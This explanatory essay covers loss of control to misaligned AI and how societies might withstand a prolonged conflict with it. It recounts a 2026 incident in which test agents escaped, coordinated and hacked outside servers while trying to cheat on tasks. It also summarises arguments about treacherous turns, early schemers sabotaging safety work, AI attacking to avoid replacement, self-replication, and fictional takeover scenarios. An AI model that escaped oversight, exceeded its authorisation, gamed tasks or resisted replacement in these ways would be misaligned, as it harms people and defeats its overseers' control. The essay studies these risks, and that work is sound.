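# Preparing Societies for a Long Conflict with Misaligned AI

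## What would it mean to prepare for a long conflict with AI?

A long conflict with misaligned AI would be a struggle between people and AI systems that lasts months or years without either side winning. No such conflict has taken place. To prepare for one, a society would plan how to maintain public order and supplies of food, water, power and medicine while the damage continues, much as governments already do for war and natural disaster. It would also have to judge how far lessons from bombed cities and flooded towns apply when the adversary is software. Most writing on AI catastrophe is about how to prevent one from starting.

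### Misaligned AI, rogue AI and loss of control

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The usual explanation is that developers train modern models by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than programming goals directly, and what scores well can differ from what the developers intended. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the published arguments, cites two claims that recur in this literature. Cotra argued in 2022 that the most straightforward route to advanced AI probably ends with people losing control of it unless developers take specific countermeasures. Dung argued that a misaligned system would try to disempower humanity, because power helps with almost any goal.

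A rogue AI is a misaligned system that operates outside human control and resists attempts to stop it. Many misaligned systems aren't rogue. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users because flattery earned good ratings is slightly misaligned, but its developer can switch it off.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition of loss of control from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), in which at least one general-purpose AI system comes to "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition of the report used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording more easily includes a conflict that people could win but only with terrible losses, which is the kind considered here. The 2025 edition also reported that experts disagreed widely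 about how likely loss of control was. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so great.

Other definitions are broader. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk that people will lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that on a loose reading, even a chatbot bypassing one of its guardrails counts as loss of control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues (2025) looked for a common, usable definition in AI research and in other safety-critical industries and did not find one.

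Gruetzemacher uses the narrow wording to separate two cases. If regaining control is impossible, no emergency plan helps, and all the useful work has to come beforehand. Plans do matter when regaining control is extremely costly, and they depend on how control was lost. Gruetzemacher calls a case "adversarial" if an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and "accidental" if control slips away through dependence on AI or through automated systems interacting too fast for anyone to supervise. A long conflict is an adversarial case in which recovery is possible but extremely costly.

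### Three layers of defence

Much of this discussion borrows its framework from *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020), which identifies three layers of defence between the origin of a danger and the death of everyone. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening. Response stops a catastrophe that has begun from becoming global. Resilience lets humanity survive and rebuild if a global catastrophe does happen.

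They use "resilience" in a narrow sense because their subject is extinction. Disaster agencies use the word more broadly, to mean a society's ability to absorb damage, keep vital functions going and recover. The broader sense fits a long conflict better, because a country could suffer badly for two years without humanity coming close to extinction.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* explains the idea through climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also build flood defences for the warming they fail to prevent. It cites road safety as a success. Thanks to seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and a change in attitudes to drink-driving, road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept rising. The comparison is only partial because a rogue AI, unlike a car, might well look for ways around whatever protects people from it.

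Resilience also affects the response layer. The main response to a rogue AI would be containment, which means cutting it off from the computers, networks, machines or power it needs. People need most of those things too. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to order an emergency shutdown when one is needed if they know their society can withstand it. Stored food and backup power would therefore provide some benefit even before anyone used them.

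Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put the layers into a formula. If *p* is the chance that a given threat ends in extinction, then

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that the threat gets past prevention, *g* is the chance that it then gets past response, given that prevention has failed, and *e* is the chance that it gets past resilience, given that both have failed. The same arithmetic works for lesser disasters, such as the collapse of a country's essential services.

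Suppose each layer fails one time in five, a number invented for illustration. The chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. Halving any one layer's chance of failure halves the combined chance, to 0.4%. It is therefore useful to compare layers by how many times a given sum of money could halve each one's chance of failure. Because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large enough budget should usually be split among all three.

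The reassuring 0.8% figure depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose instead that in one case out of ten, a single cause breaks every layer at once, such as a rogue AI getting into software that AI developers, emergency services and power companies all use. In the other nine cases the layers fail independently, each with a chance of one in nine. Someone studying a single layer would see no difference, because it still fails one time in five (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2). But the chance that all three fail is now 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1%, more than twelve times the first answer. Multiplying the chances of failure still works, but each layer's chance has to be estimated given that the earlier layers have failed, not on its own. In this example, response has about a 56% chance of failing once prevention has failed, and resilience has about a 91% chance of failing once both have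 failed. Multiplying 0.2 by those two figures again gives about 10%.

There are reasons to expect this mistake with AI in particular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can spread through all of them, and that even separately developed models may share weaknesses. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that, unlike an asteroid, a deliberate actor, human or machine, may anticipate survival plans and act against them. They also advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer. They acknowledge that their analysis leaves out interactions between the layers, but those interactions may be the larger part of the problem in a conflict with AI.

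### A sudden end, a slow fade and a long fight

The best-known AI catastrophe scenario is sudden. In a version that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use as a worked example, an AI system improves itself rapidly and unexpectedly, then kills people to pre-empt interference with its objectives. In such scenarios, the system gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough to defeat all opposition, before anyone can organise against it. People have almost no chance to respond, so nearly everything depends on prevention.

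People could also lose control to AI without any fighting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), citing work by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how AI systems could gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence until people no longer steer their own institutions. Gruetzemacher adds that a society that depends on AI for long enough may forget how to manage without it, or may be unable to agree on turning it off. Shelters and stockpiles would do little good in this scenario because there would be no attack to repel.

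In a long conflict, rogue AI systems do serious harm, but neither they nor the people trying to stop them win quickly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. A rogue AI might keep a government from running its country even if the AI could never run the country itself. Whether such a conflict could last for months or years is disputed, and the arguments need their own section.

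Researchers have given this case little attention, partly because of how they framed the problem. According to *Signals in the Noise*, the early literature treated loss of control as a threshold: a capable system either stays under human control or it does not, and the second outcome threatens humanity's existence. Someone who thinks in those terms has no reason to plan for a long conflict. Gruetzemacher also finds that the literature deals almost exclusively with prevention and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and that the most relevant work on managing an incident had appeared only within the previous year. Researchers also have few cases to study. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which asks how smaller wars might affect the danger from AI, calls its part on loss of control the most speculative because there is little direct historical or empirical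 evidence. Another reason is probably that few of the historians and disaster researchers who know how societies bear up under bombing or blackout write about AI.

### The events of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves with software tools. OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards for the test but meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got out anyway and broke into parts of the company's own research systems, then into servers belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents that should have worked separately left one another messages and divided up the tasks. One OpenAI team had noticed some of this behaviour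 in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp what it meant. A security alert on 19 July led investigators to the agents.

The agents were trying to cheat. Some of the test's 898 tasks may have had no known solution, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Some models noted in their written reasoning that an attack on an outside company was probably unauthorised, but the attack went ahead. It did not improve their scores. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and gave outside investigators six days on its premises. Two came from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinated hack that lasted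 several days.

News reports such as *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) used the word "rogue", but several specialists objected. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and member of an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, who regards the hack as an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" inside test environments with extremely lax security.

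They have a strong case on the security. But Misra's description of the agents comes close to describing misalignment, since the worry has always been that training rewards something its designers did not intend. OpenAI itself says that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The two explanations can both be true, with careless engineering letting the agents out and the agents then doing things nobody had asked them to do. Under the 2026 definition, the episode still falls well short of loss of control, because OpenAI halted the tests and quarantined the main model soon after it understood what was happening. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* nevertheless lists it among recent loss-of-control incidents, which suggests how loosely people use the term.

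Later findings partly supported each side. Sabin (2026), in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, reported in October that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems. Jack Cable, a security researcher who had studied another batch of cases, called the hacks "quite rudimentary". But in one of those cases, an agent asked only to find Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s began testing for security weaknesses when it met obstacles.

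Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a group of agents no better aligned than OpenAI's, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under common control, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had welcomed the proposal, but that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself. That is a fair concern, but it does not bear on whether Amodei's forecast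 is right.

*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that security professionals disagree about the forecast. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies, and Greg Notch of Expel called the idea far-fetched. But Rahul Madduluri of Doppel thought that persistent swarms of agents could already cause billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. Something similar happened by accident in 2024, when a faulty update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world (Ortutay). The incident is good evidence of how much depends on a few suppliers, but weaker evidence about a conflict, because no adversary was interfering with the engineers who fixed the problem.

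The most important disagreement for a long conflict is about whether AI agents could get the hardware they need. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, but AI agents need a model and a great deal of computing power. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, described this need to Sabin as a leash. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, similarly told Ortutay that today's most capable models need huge data centres, and that few places in the world could host a runaway copy. But Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies, thought an AI system might rent or hijack the machines it needed without their owners knowing what they were hosting.

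## Could an AI catastrophe be a long struggle rather than a sudden end?

Whether a rogue AI could find enough hardware is part of a wider dispute about what would happen if AI systems turned against people. Some of the best-known writers expect a sudden end, in which an AI system shows no clear hostility until it can win and then wins at once. Others expect a fight, because the AI might have to act before it was ready, defenders would have AI too, or the machines would still need people to keep them running. Still others think people could lose control of their future without any attack.

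Fear of a sudden end has spread beyond specialists. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that in September 2026, researchers at Anthropic publicly warned that rogue superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could destroy humanity. One of them, Jacob Coxon, wrote, "No other human activity poses this level of danger."

### The case for a sudden end

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes a scenario in which any fighting would be over quickly. An AI whose final goal is to please its sponsor works out that the surest method is to turn the sponsor into a grinning idiot. Nobody can stop it if it already has a decisive strategic advantage. Otherwise, it may hide the idea until it is too strong to resist, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

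*Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. According to the entry, this depends on what everyone else has, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because a ruler may need to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. An AI could therefore be strong enough to wreck a country but too weak to rule it, and a long conflict would take place in that situation.

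Bostrom's AI wins because it becomes so much stronger than everyone else. In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no smarter than people could win through their numbers. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using estimates by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to fit more copies onto each machine. Karnofsky expects them to behave like a population before a revolution, mostly avoiding uprisings that would fail and waiting for a chance to act together.

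The calculation depends heavily on who controls the computers. An AI that held only a thousandth of the hardware could run several hundred thousand copies, a workforce the size of a very large company's rather than a nation's. The comparison with revolutions also suggests a longer conflict, since civil wars often last for years. Part of Karnofsky's own account describes something like a standoff, in which AI systems gain a "headquarters" with enough weapons and human allies that governments hesitate to attack it, much as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Karnofsky treats this as a stage on the way to humanity's defeat, but it could last a long time.

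In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) rule out a long struggle. They hold that superintelligent AI would beat people as easily as chess programs beat the best human players. They argue that such an AI would know a failed attack would warn its victims, so it would hide until it could win at once. The two lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *The Problem* predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. A review in Lawfare observes that Yudkowsky's pessimism has stayed constant since 2022, although much else in AI has changed.

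The chess comparison assumes that both sides start with equal resources, as chess players do. The better player then nearly always wins, but a master who starts without a queen and both rooks can lose to a decent amateur. In a conflict with AI, people would start with nearly all the power stations, factories and weapons. A large enough gap in ability might overcome that advantage, but we cannot infer from chess how large the gap would have to be.

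### Why an AI might attack before it was ready

Hiding until victory is certain makes sense only for an AI that can wait that long. Developers often replace their models within months, so a model that expects to be replaced may have to act early or not at all.

Let *a* be the chance that an attack would succeed today and *b* the chance that it would succeed in a year. Let *r* be the chance that the developer replaces, retrains or catches the AI in the meantime. An AI that cares only about winning does better to attack today if

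*a* > (1 − *r*) × *b*

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI's attack has a 1% chance of success today and would have a 10% chance next year. If the AI has a 50% risk of being replaced before then, waiting gives it a 5% chance, so it waits. If the risk is 95%, waiting gives it only a 0.5% chance, so it attacks now, even though it will almost certainly lose.

Rival AI systems can make waiting even less attractive to a misaligned AI. Two misaligned systems with incompatible goals threaten each other as well as people, and every new model may be another contender. Suppose an AI's chance of beating people doubles each year while the number of equally matched contenders triples. Its overall chance of winning falls from 1% to about 0.7% after one year and 0.4% after two, so its chance is small now but will only get smaller. If the number of contenders grows by only 50% each year, its chance rises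 from 1% to 1.3% and then 1.8%, and it has reason to wait. An AI that improves slowly therefore has a stronger reason to attack early, so the first attacks might come from the systems least able to win.

An analysis of conflict with AI can easily leave out failed attacks. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that faces some chance of shutdown and can choose to confront people instead. Confrontation causes the AI a one-time loss, which covers the resources it uses up and any damage during the conflict. A misaligned agent in the model has no other objection to confrontation. For simplicity, the model assumes that every confrontation succeeds, so war affects the AI only through this loss.

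The early-gamble argument also has a gap, because an AI can choose not to attack at all. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes CoCo-Q, a fictional model in March 2028 that wants power but knows it has no reasonable chance of seizing it. CoCo-Q finds several security holes in its data centre, but none is promising enough to justify the risk of getting caught. It mostly does its work, quietly sabotages some safety research and never attempts a takeover. A more capable successor goes into use nine months later and eventually leads to an AI takeover, with no earlier failed attack that might have warned people.

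A misaligned AI might also try to win through its successor. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of a scheming GPT-8 that helps design GPT-9 and passes on its own objectives. Redwood Research doubts this would be easy. The developer failed to give the earlier model the intended goals, so it's unclear why that model would do better with its successor while working in secret.

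Redwood Research therefore thinks many early schemers would have poor alternatives to a bargain. In such a bargain, the developer would donate money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests, and the AI would reveal its misalignment and help make later models safe. Redwood Research uses the work of the political scientist James Fearon to explain why the two sides might fail to agree. Fearon asked in 1995 why rational parties fight destructive wars instead of settling. The parties may hide what they know about their strength, want something that neither will share, or be unable to trust each other's promises. Redwood Research considers trust the main obstacle to a bargain with an AI, partly because an AI is not a legal person and cannot sue if a company breaks its word. Distrust could also make a conflict hard to settle once it had begun.

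### Defenders would have AI too

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published "AI 2027", a forecast written as a story. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In "My response to AI 2027" (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in the story gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same.

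Buterin's main example is disease. Better air filtering and ventilation might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate alerts to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, provided that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone and that most people adopt all of them. Buterin reckons that a reduction of 10 to 20 times would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. He admits that some of these measures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world, but in the "AI 2027" scenario the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, so the second-strongest could fit sensors and filters in buildings.

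Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already had a powerful position to lose, though he doesn't promise people a clean victory. An AI facing replacement has much less to lose, so the same defences might not deter it, but they might leave enough people alive and organised to keep fighting. Good defences could therefore make an attack less likely, but a long conflict more likely if an attack happened anyway.

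All this depends on three preconditions, according to Buterin. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security without being controlled by the attacker. The attacker must be unable to hack every country's defences at once. It must also not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to mount a defence. Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about hacking than most security specialists. He argues that once developers have bug-finding AI as good as the attackers', they will find the flaws before they release their software. That may well happen eventually, but it could take a long time. Ortutay notes that schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can need years to patch software and build defences.

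A similar dispute concerns whether a country that leads in AI could gain a lasting advantage over its rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief that advanced AI will give the leader an advantage that nobody can reverse. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might dominate opponents who have today's systems but not opponents whose AI is only slightly behind. It cites Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought AI advances were rather unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance.

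The same question arises if a rogue AI is in the lead and the systems defending people are a few months behind. Historical evidence supports Ding and Dafoe. But Aschenbrenner's claim is about a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI, and no earlier general-purpose technology improved itself in that way.

### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

A sudden end in the strictest sense means extinction. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, an American research organisation, investigated whether AI could cause that in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, the scientist on the team, explained the findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill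 Off Humans?*.

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans are so numerous and widely dispersed. The team found disease harder to rule out. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But the team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone infected, though an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.

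Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, though a deliberate release of far more powerful greenhouse gases could. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's conclusion that this was a "true extinction threat" and might refute the team's hypothesis. According to the report, however, AI's part in such a scheme is unclear.

In Vermeer's account, an AI would need four things to succeed:

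- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

The last requirement follows from the need to hunt down survivors after society has collapsed. According to the passage The Sociable quotes, the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

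RAND's finding gives only limited support to the idea of a long struggle. The team deliberately set aside global catastrophe and the collapse of society, so a war that killed half of humanity would count as survival. So would a few thousand people sheltering near the poles, although they could hardly resist an AI. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI already in control would have no need to hurry. It could make some people kill others, and it would have billions of years to finish. That is a good answer on extinction, but it assumes that the AI has already won. RAND's work does suggest that killing everyone in a single blow would be difficult. An AI that tried and failed while machines still needed human labour would also have damaged the workforce it relied on.

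### Losing without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence without an overtly hostile AI or a single breakthrough. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and keep order. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens, and so does the pressure to serve people's interests. Each step may look sensible to the company or ministry that takes it, but the combined result could be an existential catastrophe.

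*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. A serious attack could interrupt both trends. Voters who had seen a rogue AI shut down their hospitals might refuse to give AI any more control, and the gradual loss of power could turn into a political or violent struggle.

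A society that had forgotten how to manage without AI might lose a conflict because of choices it made years before anyone attacked.

### Strength, warning and allies

Much of the disagreement is about how far AI would outmatch people when a conflict began. An enormous lead in every field would probably produce the sudden end that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But AI abilities have grown unevenly. A system might find software flaws better than any person while being worse than a trained electrician at repairing a substation. Such a system could do enormous damage without being able to keep control of what it seized. The length of this uneven period also matters. If systems go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman within months, as Aschenbrenner considers plausible, a long conflict could begin only during those months.

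*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that experts also disagree about whether people would detect misaligned AI in time. It cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on the best warning signs and warns that models may behave differently in tests.

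In *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?* on Cold Takes, Karnofsky expects some warning signs but thinks they could easily be confusing, as they are before a coup, because the plotters hide what they are doing. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that clear warning signs are unlikely but that there are already plenty of signs, such as an OpenAI model that tried to overwrite its successor's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

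The 2026 incident at OpenAI gives some reason for both worry and hope. The company took weeks to understand what some of its staff had noticed, but it could still halt the tests once it understood.

The length of a conflict with a rogue AI would depend on when people discovered it. If they found it while it was running in one building, they could probably switch it off. If they found it only when it was ready to win, knowing about it would help them little. A long conflict would require them to find it after it had spread but before it could defeat them.

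The number of AI systems matters too, and so does the side they take. Karnofsky rejects the hope that competing companies and governments will keep one another's AI in check. He argues that if AI systems have goals different from people's and are willing to coordinate, the outcome depends on the total strength of AI compared with that of people. OpenAI's agents did cooperate in July, but they came from one developer and were working on the same test. Systems with conflicting goals would find it harder to cooperate, because each would have to trust partners that planned to get rid of it later, and any of them could win people's favour by exposing the rest. Copies of a single model seem more likely to cooperate, so it is worrying that many organisations rely on the same few models.

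AI systems on the human side would also have handicaps. Their operators must obey the law and get permission before entering other people's networks, while a rogue AI can enter any network it manages to break into. A government that switched off every AI system as a precaution would also lose the ones that might have helped it.

EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes this contest mathematically. It treats the workforce that builds future AI as two competing pools of work, one cooperative and one uncooperative, each able to propagate itself. The outcome depends on how well each pool propagates, how often cooperative development produces uncooperative systems, how much misbehaviour people can catch, and how fast they correct it. In the good outcomes, uncooperative work stays at a low level forever, so containing it would be more like controlling malaria than fighting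 a war.

### Machines that still need people

AI self-sufficiency is the point at which AI systems could keep their power, chips and machines running without human labour. Before that point, a rogue AI that drove off or killed its workers would eventually stop running, and how soon would depend on what it ran out of.

Electricity would be the first problem. A data centre needs constant power, and its batteries and generators can usually cover a gap of only hours or days. The supply depends on power stations, fuel deliveries and crews who repair lines after storms. Cooling equipment also needs maintenance. Some spare parts are hard to get even in peacetime. Manufacturers build many large transformers to order, and a utility may wait years for one.

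Chips would last longer but would be much harder to replace. Most of the world's advanced chips come from a few factories, many of them in Taiwan. Those factories need extremely pure chemicals, thousands of skilled workers and specialized machines. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If a tenth of a rogue AI's remaining chips failed each year and it could replace none of them, it would still have 59% of its chips after five years (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Cutting off new chips would therefore have little effect in a conflict of only a year or two. Cutting off electricity or repairs would work much faster.

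Robots could in principle take over the work, but they would have to do the jobs of miners, electricians, lorry drivers and chip technicians, mostly in places built for human bodies. They would also have to build and repair other robots, which takes more motors, batteries and chips. Until robots can do all of this, each new one adds to the maintenance that people have to do.

An AI that depends on human labour may not need people's consent to get it. Karnofsky expects AI systems to recruit allies through deception, threats and genuine promises, and RAND's team also counted persuasion among the abilities an AI would need. Some workers might help without knowing it, since a crew repairing a power line could restore electricity to both a hospital and the data centre running the AI. People could use their labour as leverage only if they knew where the AI was running and could withhold support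 from it without cutting off services they need themselves.

Forecasts of when AI could do without people differ by years, and most are about other milestones. "AI 2027" implies a date around mid-2030, when an AI in its scenario, Consensus-1, kills nearly everyone and its machines keep working. In July 2025, Buterin extrapolated from the length of tasks that AI could complete alone, which had doubled about every seven months. If that trend continued, AI could work alone for the equivalent of a whole human career in the mid-2030s. Ord told Robert Wiblin that the median estimate for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038, but that it might arrive within nine months. MIRI would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

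None of these estimates establishes when AI could run a chip factory without people. An AI might seize power while people still staffed the factories. Mines, factories and power stations usually take years to build, so AI would probably match people at desk work before it became self-sufficient. The gap would be much shorter if AI sped up construction as much as "AI 2027" supposes.

### Could a rogue AI copy itself and survive?

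A conflict can drag on only if some copies of the AI keep running when people shut others down. A trained model is a set of files, so copying it is easier than running the copy on suitable hardware without anyone noticing or stopping it.

The evidence that current models could manage all of this is thin. RAND says researchers have identified warning signs of autonomous replication, deception and self-preservation in advanced models. But John Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist who doubts that a runaway model could find a host, told Ortutay in September 2026 that fears of a takeover would seem more realistic if there were even theoretical evidence that a model could copy itself onto other systems. If a model could do that, it might be shut down in one place and reappear in Russia, where the people hunting it could not follow. The two positions are compatible, because a model may show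 worrying abilities in a test and still have almost nowhere to run if it needs a huge data centre.

The scarcity of hosts helps defenders because they have fewer places to search, and a large data centre is hard to hide. *Against racing to AGI*, which discusses sabotage between rival countries, finds it plausible that a well-resourced adversary could halt AI work in a particular data centre almost instantly. A government could presumably do the same to a site on its own territory if it knew a rogue AI was there. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute worries about the case where the government doesn't know. For the AI, there might then be "no one to turn you off", Aguirre told Ortutay.

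The number of places where a rogue AI could run will probably grow, because companies keep building data centres and better algorithms let the same abilities run on less hardware. Small models already run on a single computer, though they are much less capable than the largest ones. A rogue AI might therefore have to choose between staying powerful at a few large sites and running weaker versions in thousands of ordinary places. The weaker versions could be very hard to eradicate but unable to win, so a conflict with them might go on for years.

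### When a long conflict is likeliest

A long conflict is most likely with AI systems that can hide, spread and do serious damage but cannot defeat governments that have capable AI of their own. OpenAI's agents were well below that level in July 2026, since the company could still stop them. Among systems at that level, those threatened with replacement or racing rivals are the most likely to attack. If developers offered misaligned systems a tolerable alternative, fewer might risk an attack, but those that refused the offer could be the patient ones that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most.

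A long struggle would also require that neither side could quickly eliminate the other. Capable models would have to run on hardware too common for governments to police, so that no single raid could destroy them all. The AI would still have to rely on people for power and repairs, so that it could not discard them. Cutting off that supply would also have to shut down much of human society, so that people could not easily do it.

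If Thickstun is right about hardware, the period in which a long struggle is possible has not begun. It would end when AI became self-sufficient or gained a lead that the defenders' AI could not match. On the timetable of "AI 2027", that would happen by about 2030, and a patient AI might wait until then. If progress is slower, as Buterin and Ord think more likely, the period could last a decade or more. Many generations of models would be developed in that time, and a long conflict could begin if just one of them attacked too early to win but had spread too widely to remove.

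## What would such a conflict look like, and how could it end?

Every detailed account of a fight with a rogue AI is fiction. People who study AI have written several as forecasting exercises, with dates and numbers. These accounts differ on who would notice the AI, what it would do and how long the struggle would last.

### Four imagined conflicts

*Scale Was All We Needed, At First* (Mukobi, 2023) is a story that covers only the opening days of such a conflict. On 26 December 2024, Google DeepMind announces that its most advanced model has escaped by manipulating employees and exploiting unknown software flaws. The model, which calls itself ALICE, is running in at least seven of Google's data centres without permission. Scams soon cost people millions of dollars, strangers receive threatening orders to deliver raw materials, and cyberattacks damage public infrastructure. Some people riot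 over their lost savings, and others join cults that worship a "digital god". The story ends when ALICE phones the US president with demands.

*How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* describes a war of about six months. An AI called U3 escapes onto the internet unnoticed and develops biological weapons with the help of scientists who think they are working on a cure for Alzheimer's disease. It also provokes a conflict between the United States and China. In June 2026 it releases engineered pathogens in 30 major cities. U3 has already vaccinated criminal gangs and cults, which rebuild industry for it while the rest of society collapses. It offers the other survivors vaccines and hardy crops in return for surrender, and by the end of the year it has outlasted those who refuse.

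Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), which branches off from "AI 2027", describes much weaker AI systems and a much longer conflict. In mid-2026 a developer openly releases a model that can copy itself from one rented computer to another. About 100,000 copies are running by November, and about a million by early 2027. Ånestrand supposes that 70% of them try to earn money, 20% work in cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% set out to do harm. Governments know about the copies almost from the start, but removing them all would mean shutting down most data centres, so they go after the most harmful ones.

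The destructive 3% attack power grids, ports and water treatment plants. Most of these attacks fail, because the AI systems hack no better than human professionals. But they also attack poorly defended targets that human attackers usually leave alone, such as disaster relief operations. Poorer countries suffer most. Some protests against AI draw more than 50,000 people, while a few million people and several hundred thousand rogue AIs campaign together for AI rights.

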